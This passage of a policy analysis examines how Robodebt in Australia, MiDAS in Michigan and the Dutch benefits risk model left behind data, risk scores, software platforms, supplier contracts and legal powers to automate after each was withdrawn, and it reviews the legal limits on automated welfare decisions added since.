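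A discrepancy can still lead Services Australia to stop a payment, change its rate or raise a debt for past payments, according to *Data matching*, the agency's current instructions to staff. Staff also have a procedure called an Earned Income Intervention.

The royal commission concluded that there was a "serious question" about whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed income data to the benefits agency, but it did not find the disclosures unlawful. Tax officers may disclose this information to the agency for the purpose of administering social security law. The commission reasoned that an officer couldn't lawfully be satisfied of that purpose without knowing how the agency would use the information. The agency had not been open about this, and the protocol did not describe its practice accurately. The commission also criticised the agency for mistaken identity matches and for failing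 to destroy data after use.

It made two recommendations about the exchanges. Recommendation 16.1 was to get legal advice on the whole process, from the first data transfer to the last. Recommendation 16.2 was for the two agencies to review how they ran and documented their joint programmes, including whether each protocol complied with the law. The government accepted both.

By November 2024 the government had marked the first recommendation as implemented. Independent lawyers had advised that the annual match and the payroll exchange complied with tax, social security and privacy law. The governance review was still under way, the only one of the 26 recommendations led by Services Australia that the agency had not finished, according to the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*.

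A year later, the ANAO found that neither the legal advice nor the review had considered the Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990. The Act regulates the use of tax file numbers, Australia's personal tax identifiers, to match benefit and tax records. It limits the agency to nine matching cycles a year and requires reports to parliament. The agency stated in its 2016–17 annual report that it no longer operated under the Act and had moved to voluntary guidelines, which allow more frequent matching and don't require these reports. The agency had not recorded a reason for the change or sought legal advice.

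The agency would presumably argue that the payment-summary exchange was never part of the programme under the 1990 Act, as the 2017 protocol states. But the voluntary guidelines do not generally apply to matches that use tax file numbers, and six of the nine published protocols that the auditors examined involve them. The agency may therefore have left binding rules for voluntary ones that do not cover all of its work. In July 2025 it told the auditors that it had asked its lawyers to consider the Act. The lawyers had not finished by November, so the main legal question about the agency's matching was still unresolved going into 2026.

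The tax office's website adds to the confusion, since in June 2025 it described sending income data to Services Australia under the same Act. This may refer to matching for the Department of Veterans' Affairs, which was still using the Act in 2019 with technical help from Services Australia. The page could also be out of date.

### The Dutch fraud register and its back-ups

The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, recorded possible fraud in a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud-signalling facility. Some entries were based on very little evidence. *Uw gegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, the Belastingdienst's letter to people in the register, gives the examples of a municipality asking for someone's income and a tax return with high travel costs from a person who lived near work. An entry could lead an official to check a tax return or benefit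 application by hand. In some cases the administration also wrongly used an entry to refuse a voluntary debt settlement.

The Belastingdienst switched the register off on 27 February 2020. It admitted that it had broken privacy law by giving too many employees access and keeping data too long, and that some entries should never have been there. In *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen*, its written answers to questions from September 2020, the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) told parliament that the number of employees with access had reached 4,249, of whom 930 could also change entries.

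The register had no delete function, so the administration used a specially written program to erase every signal recorded before 1 January 2014. It kept one back-up from before the deletion and one from after, so the older entries disappeared only from the working register.

Staff can get a copy of these back-ups only if the head of the Belastingdienst, the head of Toeslagen or both approve its release, and the Belastingdienst's chief information security officer oversees the procedure. At the time of the ministry's answers, the Dutch data protection authority had a copy for its investigation. Officials who handled people's requests to see their own data could also use a copy, and the ministry planned to give the relevant part to the staff who assess parents' compensation claims. The copy for personal requests includes the deleted entries. Without them, someone registered in 2013 could not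 find out what the administration had recorded.

After the register was switched off, Toeslagen still had other lists of people whom officials treated differently. About 77,000 people were on a list for "deviating treatment", 3,550 on a supervision list and about 350,000 on an exclusion list. Toeslagen was clearing these lists when parliament asked the government to stop deleting records. The ministry replied that it understood the request and would look for a way to preserve the information for investigators.

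### Where the risk scores went

Staff at Toeslagen also used the risk model's scores for purposes other than picking applications to check. The government commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate these uses, and PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) covers 2013 to July 2020. PwC studied about 2,000 documents and spoke to more than 50 employees.

Toeslagen's fraud screening team used the scores of more than 9,000 people in 41 of the 79 preliminary assessments that PwC examined. In three of these, involving 139 people, the scores helped persuade the team to recommend a full investigation. The Dutch Ministry of Finance described another investigation in which officials gave the scores as a reason for examining 41 people. Officials afterwards stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. It isn't clear how many of the 15 would have kept their benefits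 if nobody had looked at the scores.

Toeslagen also used the scores to suggest addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. It picked 107 addresses at least partly because of a risk score, including 56 for which the score was the only reason. An inspection could go ahead only if a second organisation also selected the address, which limited the harm, and Toeslagen eventually changed benefits at 11 of the 107. It kept using the scores to select addresses until mid-July 2020, eight months after it had withdrawn the model from its main task.

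Toeslagen also reused the model's prepared data in a model that predicted problematic repayments and in several selection rules. One of these rules could require an applicant unknown to the office to appear at a counter in person. In a pilot called Green Lane, staff tested whether they could approve every low-scoring application without examining it. Toeslagen would then have used the scores to clear cases without officials as well as to choose cases for them, but it never adopted the idea.

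PwC found no evidence that Toeslagen had passed scores to other parts of the tax administration or to other agencies, and employees reported refusing requests from outside. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because nobody had kept a record of occasional sharing within Toeslagen and the investigators did not search individual employees' mailboxes. An agency that may want to withdraw a score later needs to log who receives it from the start, because a search years later can miss informal uses.

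By 2024 Toeslagen had become more willing to stop using data when it was unsure of the justification. That January the government announced that the office would pause its use of data from its web portal. The office had used this data only to improve its services, but had not established that the processing was proportionate to that purpose. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament that by December the office was preparing to start again. Staff had worked out which data they needed and were writing a privacy assessment, but they first had to rebuild some of the software, which they expected to take several more months. The ability to use data can evidently decay within a year if nobody maintains it. The delay also gave the office time to define its purpose before resuming.

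### Deleting records that victims need

Old records can harm people again, as the spread of the Dutch scores showed. Deleting them is the surest protection, but it can also destroy the only proof of what an agency did. Toeslagen had destroyed about 9,000 appeal files before the government halted the destruction of benefit records. The ministry believed it could reconstruct most of the history from scanned letters and decisions stored on TVS, the payment platform. If Toeslagen had also dismantled the platform and its records, parents would have had much less to rely on. In Australia, too, staff could identify averaged debts for refund only by looking through the stored earnings.

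Records can also help establish what a model did. In 2024 Toeslagen compared a sample of old files of people its model had selected with files from other checks. Officials did not appear to have treated the model's cases more harshly than the others. The study did not address whether the model had selected people fairly, but nobody could have tested either question without the files.

A sealed archive is a reasonable compromise. The agency removes the data from its working systems and allows access only for investigations, personal requests and compensation. The FSV back-ups come close to this, but the people who approve access run the organisations that misused the register. An independent custodian would be a stronger safeguard. The arrangement also has no fixed end. The administration keeps the copies until it no longer needs them, and the security officer periodically reviews whether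 they are still needed. A better rule would set a deletion date after the last deadline for claims and require a public decision to extend it.

Purpose limits are necessary for data that an agency still uses, but they work only if someone enforces them. The risk scores were meant for selecting applications to check, but staff used them to choose addresses. Technical restrictions would help more than a written purpose. If the fraud team had been unable to open the scores, it would have had to request access, and someone would have had to consider whether to grant it.

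Deletion deadlines need the same practical support. The 2017 Australian protocol required the agency to destroy unmatched data within 90 days, but the royal commission found that the agency had failed to destroy information after use. The agency's protocol for payroll data still cited a disposal authority that the National Archives had revoked in July 2019, before the match began. In July 2025, when the agency had been receiving near-real-time payroll records for more than four years, it told the auditors that it was developing a new disposal policy.

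Regulators can also order an organisation to delete a model as well as the data behind it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Such an order prevents an organisation from still benefiting from unlawful data after erasing it. A similar order against Toeslagen would have had to cover the model, the scores in fraud files and the prepared data in other selection rules. It would also have needed an exception for a sealed copy of the model, so that investigators could still test how it had treated people but officials could no longer run it on new applications.

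## The platforms and supplier contracts that remained

An agency can do little with old records and scores unless it has software to process them and people who understand that software. Michigan kept MiDAS until 9 November 2026, about eleven years after it had stopped the system from issuing fraud findings by itself. The Dutch office kept its payment platform, TVS, when it retired the risk model, and Services Australia kept the website and debt system it had used for Robodebt. All three agencies needed their platforms for ordinary work, but Michigan's contracts show that it was also paying for new fraud detection software after 2015.

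### The companies behind MiDAS

Michigan relied on three companies for MiDAS and its accompanying fraud software. FAST Enterprises built the platform from FastUI, its ready-made unemployment software, according to the company's own case study, *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing*. The consultancy CSG ran the project office. SAS Institute, which makes data analysis software, supplied a separate fraud detection system.

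Before the platform existed, CSG helped the state write the call for tenders, choose a supplier and negotiate terms under a contract from January 2010. It then oversaw the supplier's work. The Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget's *Change Notice No. 11 to Contract No. 071B0200123* (2014) lists the project office's other tasks, which included the fraud detection software and improvements to how the agency found and collected overpayments. The contract's value doubled from $9.2 million in January 2012 to $18.4 million two years later. CSG charged by the hour, so each extra project brought in more money. It had also taken part in nearly every stage, and an agency struggles to recover the knowledge a consultant gains this way once the consultant leaves.

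The contract ran to 18 January 2015, seven months before the agency turned off automatic fraud findings. Three one-year extension options remained, but it is unclear whether the state used them.

### Fraud software that arrived after the reversal

The state signed its contract with SAS in December 2012. Route Fifty's *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (2013) reported that officials wanted to catch fraudulent unemployment claims before paying them, and eventually to look for fraud across every executive department. The first two modules covered unemployment insurance and food aid. The state later amended the contract to add two more for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

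The first term of the SAS contract ended in December 2015, four months after the agency withdrew MiDAS's authority to decide fraud cases. The state renewed the contract twice, extending it to December 2017, and its total value reached $14.3 million. The Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget's *Change Notice Number 13 to Contract Number 071B3200061* (2017) and the earlier notices attached to it also show that the unemployment module was late. The module's one-year warranty ended on 30 December 2016, which implies that it began around the end of 2015. Paid support started on 31 December 2016, at about $337,000 for the first year. The parties also set prices for six further years of support, though the state did not have to buy all six.

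Given these dates, SAS's module probably did not produce the mass of fraud findings between 2013 and 2015, which came from the logic trees in MiDAS. Michigan also appears to have been introducing new software to flag suspicious unemployment claims at about the time it stopped using the old software to determine fraud. It is unclear how many claims the module flagged or whether the agency still used it after 2017.

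In April 2017 the state and SAS agreed on a Medicaid trial in which SAS specialists would send officials up to 50 "highly suspicious" alerts a month. Officials could reject an alert, or accept it and take no action. SAS would receive its fee of $316,535 only if the accepted alerts added up to at least $14 million in potential overpayments, which gave it a reason to look for large sums. The state could stop the trial after six months if it judged at least 40 percent of the alerts to be false or not worth pursuing. If the trial continued, the specialists' way of sorting alerts would become part of the automated system. Through successive amendments, a contract for unemployment and food-aid software had grown to include a plan to automate more of the fraud screening in health care.

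### Replacing MiDAS

Michigan did not invite bids for a new unemployment platform until March 2022. The pandemic accounts for some of the delay, because changing platforms would have been hard while payments were surging. The agency paid about $27 billion to more than 2.3 million claimants in 2020, compared with nearly $800 million in 2019, according to the Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget's *UIA Unemployment Insurance Solution RFP* (2022), the call for tenders. But the agency had already kept MiDAS for more than four years between the 2015 order and the pandemic.

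When the state replaced MiDAS, its main complaint was that the platform was slow to change. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency's director, Julia Dale, told reporters the system's limits had "hamstrung" the agency. In November 2022 the agency chose the consultancy Deloitte from five bidders. The losing bidders included FAST, which Government Technology described as the current vendor. FAST had therefore remained the vendor for at least seven years after August 2015.

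The state signed a ten-year contract with Deloitte on 28 April 2023, at an estimated cost of $78 million. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) projected two years to full operation, but it took three and a half. The agency split the launch of the new platform, MiUI, into two stages. Its *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025) set out a plan for employers to move their tax accounts in December 2025 and for claimants to follow the following summer. Employers would use both systems in between.

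The agency then postponed the first stage, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency Delays the Rollout of MiUI System* (2025). The tax functions went live on 23 February 2026, after a four-day shutdown of the old web portal that Hoodline's *Michigan's UIA to Undergo System Upgrade, Temporary Shutdown of MiWAM Scheduled* (2026) had announced. In its newsletter, *MiUI Unemployment Update*, the agency promised the benefits functions for later in the year, and they opened on 9 November.

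Moving to a new platform was disruptive as well as slow. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had told workers and businesses in *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) not to expect any interruption in its services. The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michigan Sets Nov. 9 Launch for New Unemployment System* (2026) warned of a weekend's downtime for moving the data, but the shutdown lasted a week. The state also advertised for outside consultants to coordinate with Deloitte (HigherGov, *MiUI Business Management Consultant*), a job similar to the one CSG had done on MiDAS.

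These costs help explain why an agency with a discredited system might switch off one feature and keep the rest. In 2015 the director needed only to give an order to disable the feature. Replacing the platform, besides costing money, took more than four and a half years from the call for tenders.

It is also unclear how much of MiDAS remains. In 2023 the agency promised to replace both MiDAS and MiWAM, the web portal people used to access it. According to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026), MiWAM is now permanently offline. The agency has presumably stopped using the rest of MiDAS too, but taking a portal offline does not delete the rules and records behind it, and the agency may need those records for old appeals.

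### What MiUI does about fraud

The state would have disqualified any bidder for the new platform that left out fraud detection. Deloitte's product, which 15 states already used, came with what the agency called a "robust and comprehensive fraud detection program". The agency later said the system would connect to other databases to identify fraudulent claims. The Michigan Manufacturers Association's *MiUI* lists increased fraud detection and streamlined manual processes among the system's benefits.

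The MiDAS tender had called for decisions without staff, but the 2022 tender's glossary gives "adjudicators" the job of resolving issues related to fraud and non-compliance. This suggests that the state expected people to make these decisions, though a glossary entry would not stop the agency from automating them later.

The new platform, MiUI, still uses the fact-finding questionnaire. It requires claimants to certify every week instead of every two weeks, and during the changeover some received notices that they had certified late. The agency acknowledged that its own downtime or the new schedule could be the cause. It urged people to answer any questionnaire promptly, and promised to review each case and excuse most of them. A late certification is much less serious than the fraud accusations under MiDAS, but the new platform may still have flagged people because of a problem the agency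 caused.

The agency has not explained in its announcements what happens in MiUI when a claimant fails to answer, whether the software ranks claims by risk or drafts findings for employees to approve, or whether Deloitte's product includes an automatic fraud decision that Michigan has left switched off. A dormant feature would matter most for judging how easily the agency could resume automated fraud decisions, because it could turn the feature on without building anything. The best places to check would be the signed contract and Deloitte's completed specification worksheet, which covered the detailed business requirements and counted for 40 of the 100 points in the scoring of bids.

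### Why the Netherlands could not switch off TVS

Toeslagen could retire the risk model and still pay households, but it needed TVS, which supplied data to the model, to calculate the payments.

Toeslagen calculates allowances continuously. It pays each allowance in twelve monthly advances, then fixes the final amount after the year ends and pays or reclaims the difference. While it is settling one year it is paying the next, and in December it calculates the advances for the year after that. For 2025 it paid more than 8.1 million allowances worth €21.6 billion, or about €1.8 billion a month, according to Dienst Toeslagen's annual report, *Jaarrapportage 2025*. Six million households depended on them. About 72 percent of the allowances were for health insurance or for families with children, and the old risk model had never screened either kind.

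The office could not do this work by hand for even a short time. In all of 2025 its staff handled 250,000 calculations that the system had set aside. A fault in December delayed payments to about 180,000 people by one day, and the director wrote that the public reaction showed how much households relied on the money. Dienst Toeslagen says that calculating and paying allowances requires a stable, automated mass process, with manual work for whatever it cannot handle.

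The Netherlands therefore still makes many decisions automatically. Calculating an allowance is a decision that binds a household, and usually no official looks at it. In some cases the office also changes an advance without a request, to save the household from a debt later. It uses only data it considers reliable and tells the people affected, who can change the amount back. The 2020 shutdown ended one method of choosing cases to check, while other automation at Toeslagen continued.

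In 2025 the office began exploring a way to give its staff a better overview of each person's case, but it postponed the project because it needed its IT capacity for a planned reform of childcare funding. An agency that has to postpone even modest improvements to its platform is unlikely to choose to replace it completely.

### Whether the suppliers stayed as well

An agency can keep a platform after its contract with the supplier ends, by hiring another company to maintain the software or by maintaining it in-house. The claim that supplier contracts persisted in all three countries therefore needs separate evidence, and the only such evidence is Michigan's contracts.

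| Country | Software that stayed | What the agency dropped | Evidence about suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiDAS, until November 2026 | Automatic fraud findings, and eventually the platform | FAST stayed until at least November 2022, and SAS's contract ran until at least December 2017. CSG's last confirmed term ended in January 2015 |
| Australia | The website for income reviews and the debt system, until at least 2021 | Averaged income as proof of a debt | Unclear for both IT contractors and debt collectors |
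| Netherlands | TVS | The risk model | Unclear |

Australia's debt system stayed in use after Robodebt ended, and the agency said the system limited how debts could be frozen afterwards. But it is not clear from this who maintained the system, or whether the agency renewed, replaced or ended its contracts with private debt collectors. The contracts and their end dates would answer both questions, as they would for TVS.

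### How a new platform can inherit old functions

Replacing a platform lets an agency drop a bad rule, but the usual process tends to preserve existing rules because someone has to describe what the agency does now before a supplier can configure new software. Michigan's experts began mapping the agency's main processes and identifying "pain points" soon after it chose Deloitte. This was sensible preparation, but a rule that hurts claimants and gives staff no trouble could be recorded as a requirement for the new system.

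The supplier also brings its own functions. The 2022 tender distinguished configuration (choosing among options the developer has already built) from customization (writing new code). Michigan wanted less custom code so that it could change the system faster. In its *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency praised the new "open system" for giving it easier access to its own data and letting it make changes quickly in a crisis. An agency with that flexibility can correct a harmful rule in days or introduce one just as quickly, so MiUI may well have given Michigan more latent capacity than MiDAS did.

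Moving data to a new platform can also carry over old decisions. Suppose Anna, the shop worker, was once found to have committed fraud but won her appeal. If the old platform stored the finding in one field and the appeal in another, and staff copied only the first, the new platform would list her as having committed fraud. A rule that flags claims from past offenders would then flag her next claim.

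Michigan's 2022 draft contract addressed a different risk, dependence on a supplier. It counted source code as part of the system the state was buying. The supplier would still have obligations on state data and the transition to a successor after the contract ended, and the state could demand a complete copy of the software if the supplier went bankrupt. The state also excluded any company that had helped to write the tender. Bidders could propose changes to these terms, so the signed contract may differ. Such terms make it easier to leave a supplier, but they do not prevent an old function from coming back, because a state that owns the code and data can take both to the next platform.

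The draft's section on accessibility is a better model for that purpose. It required the supplier to meet a named standard, ensure that no update undermined it, supply evidence on request and fix any failure at its own expense. Breaking these terms would be a material breach. Michigan could write a ban on automatic fraud findings in the same way. Before each update, the supplier would leave a test claimant's questionnaire unanswered and confirm that no fraud finding appeared until an official had recorded evidence of intent.

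The strictest rule would require the supplier to remove the automatic decision feature from the software. This could be expensive because 15 states use the product and Michigan would need its own version. A cheaper rule would let the supplier activate the feature only after a contract amendment is signed and published. The state should also avoid paying suppliers according to how much suspected fraud they find, as it did in the Medicaid trial.

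A contract can stop a supplier from restoring an automatic decision on its own initiative, but the agency can still agree to amend the contract, so a lasting ban has to come from the law.

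## The legal powers to automate that remained, and the limits added since

An agency can stop software from making decisions and still keep the legal power to start again. Services Australia stopped basing debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, but section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, which allows computer programs to make social security decisions, stayed in force. Limits are stricter in Michigan, where state and federal rules now prohibit the state from finding fraud by software alone, and in the Netherlands, where EU law restricts automated decisions. It is less clear how far these rules apply to software that only selects people for officials to check.

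### Section 6A after Robodebt

Under section 6A, the Secretary (the head of the responsible department) may "arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* still cites the section.

Section 6A remained in force because Robodebt's legal defect was the evidence it relied on, not its use of a computer program. The Amato orders therefore did not affect the power to automate, and none of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called for repealing it.

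A new power of this kind would now face more scrutiny. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), advice from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, tells agencies they need express legislative authority before a computer system can make a decision under legislation. The bill must name, by title, the person who has ultimate responsibility. It typically treats the computer's decision as that person's own, which makes them accountable but does not require them to look at any case. Agencies also have to consult the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees then check whether the program would make decisions that call for judgement or apply fixed criteria where each case deserves its own assessment.

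These checks apply when an agency wants a new law. Services Australia already has the power under section 6A, so it could let a program make another social security decision without asking parliament. The drafting guidance does not require an agency to notify parliament before restarting a program under an existing power.

### The framework Australia has promised

The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under this framework, people could seek review of automated decisions and read a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

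The government accepted both recommendations in its response, which *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* (Gallagher, Shorten and Dreyfus) dates to 13 November 2023. But accepting a recommendation to *consider* a law commits a government to very little. A year later the Australian Government listed both as "ongoing".

It then consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Half of the survey respondents wanted stricter rules for automated decisions than for human ones, and none wanted looser rules. Twenty volunteers are too few to represent public opinion, but in submissions and meetings, people also called for explanations, review rights and checks before an agency starts using a system. In August 2025 the department was still considering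 the feedback. In July 2026, three years after the royal commission reported, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

For now, outsiders can't easily tell which agencies use their powers to automate decisions. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with these powers and found that only four disclosed using them, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Nine others referred to automated decisions without confirming that they used them. None published a policy on their use. If one of these agencies restarted a program it had withdrawn, it might not disclose the restart on its website.

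Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 to speed up reform. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, Chaney (2026) argued that the delay was harming vulnerable people. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the bill would carry out both recommendations, and that the government had not committed to introducing safeguards. A machine-written summary on the bill tracker OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), describes required risk assessments and a general ban on automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions. The bill would regulate automation that other laws permit, so section 6A would remain, but agencies would have to meet conditions to use it. The tracker records no progress since the day the bill was introduced.

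Meanwhile, the government has sought wider powers. Its 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, allows computers to make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, the kinds of decision that call for the most caution under the drafting guidance. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner quoted by iTnews, objected that people would find it harder to get an automated decision reviewed. Weisenberger reported in August, in *Robodebt encore?* (2026), that the bill had passed a parliamentary vote. Australia has therefore moved faster on new powers to automate than on the general limits it promised after Robodebt.

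### How parliament legalised an unlawful calculation

Legislation may later undo even a finding that a method was unlawful. In December 2025 the Australian parliament retrospectively validated income apportionment, which, like averaging, spreads wages over time, but starts from a single pay period instead of a whole year.

Suppose the warehouse worker receives A$1,400 for 14 days, four of which fall in one benefit fortnight and ten in the next. Apportionment spreads the pay evenly at A$100 a day, so it assigns A$400 to the first fortnight and A$1,000 to the second. This can be wrong if the worker did most of the work in the first four days, but the error only moves money between neighbouring fortnights. Averaging an annual total could assign wages to a fortnight months after the job had ended.

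The benefits agency had probably used apportionment since the early 1990s. The law allowed it to spread income across the days of one benefit period, but not across several periods, according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025). As many as 5.5 million debts may be affected. Without apportionment, the debt would have been slightly higher in about 35 to 40 percent of the cases that Services Australia sampled.

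Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) declares that past decisions are not invalid merely because the agency used apportionment. It covers wages earned between July 1991 and early December 2020, after which new income rules made the method unnecessary. The minister introduced the bill on 4 September 2025, and it became law on 4 December 2025.

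Parliament deliberately excluded the averaging in every version of Robodebt from validation. The Act lists these versions by name, starting with the manual programme of April 2015, so the exclusion applies whether a person or a program did the averaging. The exclusion leaves those old calculations as unlawful as they were, but does not limit the decisions a computer may make.

The Act also sets out how the agency treats old wages in new decisions. If the records show the benefit fortnight in which the person earned the money, the agency assigns it to that fortnight. Otherwise it apportions the money over the pay period, or, if it doesn't know the pay period, counts the money when the person received it. These rules probably don't allow averaging to return, because an annual total from the tax office identifies neither a fortnight nor a pay period. But a program could follow them, and section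 6A presumably allows the agency to use one.

Victoria Legal Aid objected that the validation let the government keep recovering the affected debts and keep what people had already repaid. It also pointed out that the High Court had found other lawful ways to recalculate the debts. In that ruling, on 17 June 2026, the court accepted the government's reading of the old law. People with an affected debt can apply for a payment of up to A$600 per debt, according to the Department of Social Services (2026). The validation had a reasonable purpose, since recalculating millions of debts from old payslips would have been very hard. The validation also means a government with enough votes can make an unlawful inference lawful within months, including retrospectively.

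### What Michigan may no longer automate

The US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), dated 1 October, requires every state to have agency staff make all findings of fraud. The department issued it a few weeks after Michigan's director told federal officials that she had found no substantive limit on automatic adjudication. The department reasoned that a finding of fraud depends on credibility and intent, which an automated system may not determine. A state that ignores the letter risks losing its eligibility for the federal grants that pay for running its unemployment programme.

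The letter also requires an agency to tell the claimant what it found, give them time to respond and verify the information independently before it declares an overpayment based on a data match. The department later explained in a set of questions and answers, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, that agencies must verify a match with a different source, such as the employer or the claimant, and that a second database is not enough.

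Under these answers, the agency also may not divide a quarterly total across the weeks when neither the employer nor the claimant supplies weekly wages, so it could not turn Anna's 6,500 into 500 a week. It may spread wages over a pay period of up to one month, but only after trying again to get weekly figures and giving the claimant a chance to rebut the result.

The department still allows software to issue a non-fraud overpayment if the claimant had adequate notice and did not respond, and the agency has enough information from someone else about that week. Suppose Anna's employer confirms that she earned 800 in the sixth week of the quarter, when she also received a benefit of 300. If Anna ignores the notice, software may issue a debt of 300 without further staff action, but it may not find that she committed fraud. Her silence can also stop later payments, but it alone does not prove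 that earlier ones were wrong.

In 2017, Michigan's legislature also banned fraud determinations based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The agency has stopped making purely automated fraud findings, and state law now prohibits them. The ban covers only fraud, so it still permits the automated overpayment determinations that federal rules allow. An official's cursory approval might also be enough to keep a finding from being based "solely" on a computer-identified discrepancy. The federal letter is stricter on this point because it requires staff to investigate the conflict in the evidence and judge the claimant's intent themselves.

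Under the federal letter, as under the state ban, software may still choose whom to investigate, but the federal rules limit how long an investigation can delay payments to someone already receiving benefits. The agency must either make a determination or pay by the end of the week after it detects an issue, which gives it at most 10 days. A claimant could still face an unjustified investigation, but would not wait a month or more for money as some Dutch applicants did.

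The letter is easier to withdraw than the state ban because the department wrote it and could replace it. The department's page for *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16* lists it as active, with a continuing term. Without the letter, a federal computer-matching statute would still require independent verification for certain matches with federal databases, and the statutory duty to offer a fair hearing would remain.

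### What European law says about decisions and selection

The Dutch government stopped its benefits risk model under a law that already applied to it, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. The GDPR had applied for two years when management shut the model down in July 2020, so a legal prohibition evidently does not ensure that an agency will check its own software.

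One exception in Article 22 covers automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The Netherlands used this exception in article 40 of its implementing act. Under that article, a public body may automate a decision it needs to make for a legal duty or a public task, unless the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to assess or predict something about a person). This helps explain why TVS can calculate allowances without an official, while a model that predicts who has probably made an error is in a weaker legal position.

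The main uncertainty is whether choosing someone for a check counts as a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores a person's ability to repay, producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having one party calculate the score and another announce the result.

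The ruling alarmed Dutch officials because their selection tools also produce a score or a flag before a person decides. The state's lawyers and the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, then gave the finance ministry conflicting advice. According to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of these tools in Dutch government, the authority advised in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that automated risk selection is not necessarily an automated decision. Much depends on how seriously the selection itself affects the person and on whether an official meaningfully examines the case before any legal consequence follows.

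The authority's approach is more convincing than a rule that covers all selection or none. If software puts Anna's claim in a queue and an official examines it the same afternoon, the selection has hardly affected her. But if the selection holds back her first payment for a month, it has seriously affected her before anyone has looked at her file. By this reasoning, the old Dutch model could have fallen under Article 22 for some new applicants, even though officials made the final decisions.

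The government acknowledged in answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the norms for automated risk selection had not yet fully taken shape. In August 2025 the data protection authority asked the tax administration for a plan, due by 1 December, to test its selection tools against Article 22 and other requirements (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The authority also wanted the administration to assess whether it needed a specific law for automated selection. Such a law could impose clear safeguards, but it could also give the administration a firmer power to select people by profile.

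The EU's AI Act will add duties without banning these systems. It classes as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Requirements for high-risk systems include human oversight, record-keeping and risk management. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

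Whichever date applies, whether the Act covers a selection tool depends on how the tool works. A trained model that looks for people who may not qualify for an allowance arguably evaluates their eligibility. But the Act's definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula and the logic trees in MiDAS would probably have fallen outside it, although both did more direct harm than a model that only ranks cases.

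### What it takes to undo each limit

| Limit | Example | What an agency needs to undo it | Would outsiders know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal instruction | Michigan's order of August 2015 to turn off automatic fraud findings | A new order from its director | Not necessarily |
| Court settlement | The Zynda agreement of 2017 | The plaintiffs' consent or a court's approval | The plaintiffs should |
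| Statute | Michigan's ban on fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies | A new law | Yes, because the legislature votes in public |

An internal instruction can be hard to reverse if a court has ruled on the same question. Services Australia could have withdrawn its November 2019 instruction at any time, but any new debt based on averaging alone would have been very easy to challenge, mostly because of the court's declaration in Amato but also because of the refunds.

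A settlement protects people only within its terms, and someone has to notice a breach and return to court to enforce it. The Zynda plaintiffs had the support of a union and experienced lawyers. A claimant acting alone who suspected that software had made a decision would have trouble proving it without the agency's records.

Statutes generally last longest, but a determined government can change one quickly, as when parliament took three months to validate apportionment. Article 22 is better protected because the Dutch parliament cannot repeal EU law. However, the article has an exception for national laws, so an ordinary Dutch statute could permit much of what it would otherwise prohibit.

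Few of these limits require approval before a restart. The US Department of Labor declines to certify vendors' products in advance and may object only after a system is running. A Dutch ministerial promise to inform parliament carries political weight but is not a legal condition. The GDPR comes closest. It requires an organisation to assess the risks before it starts high-risk processing and to consult the regulator if it cannot reduce them enough, but the organisation writes the assessment itself.

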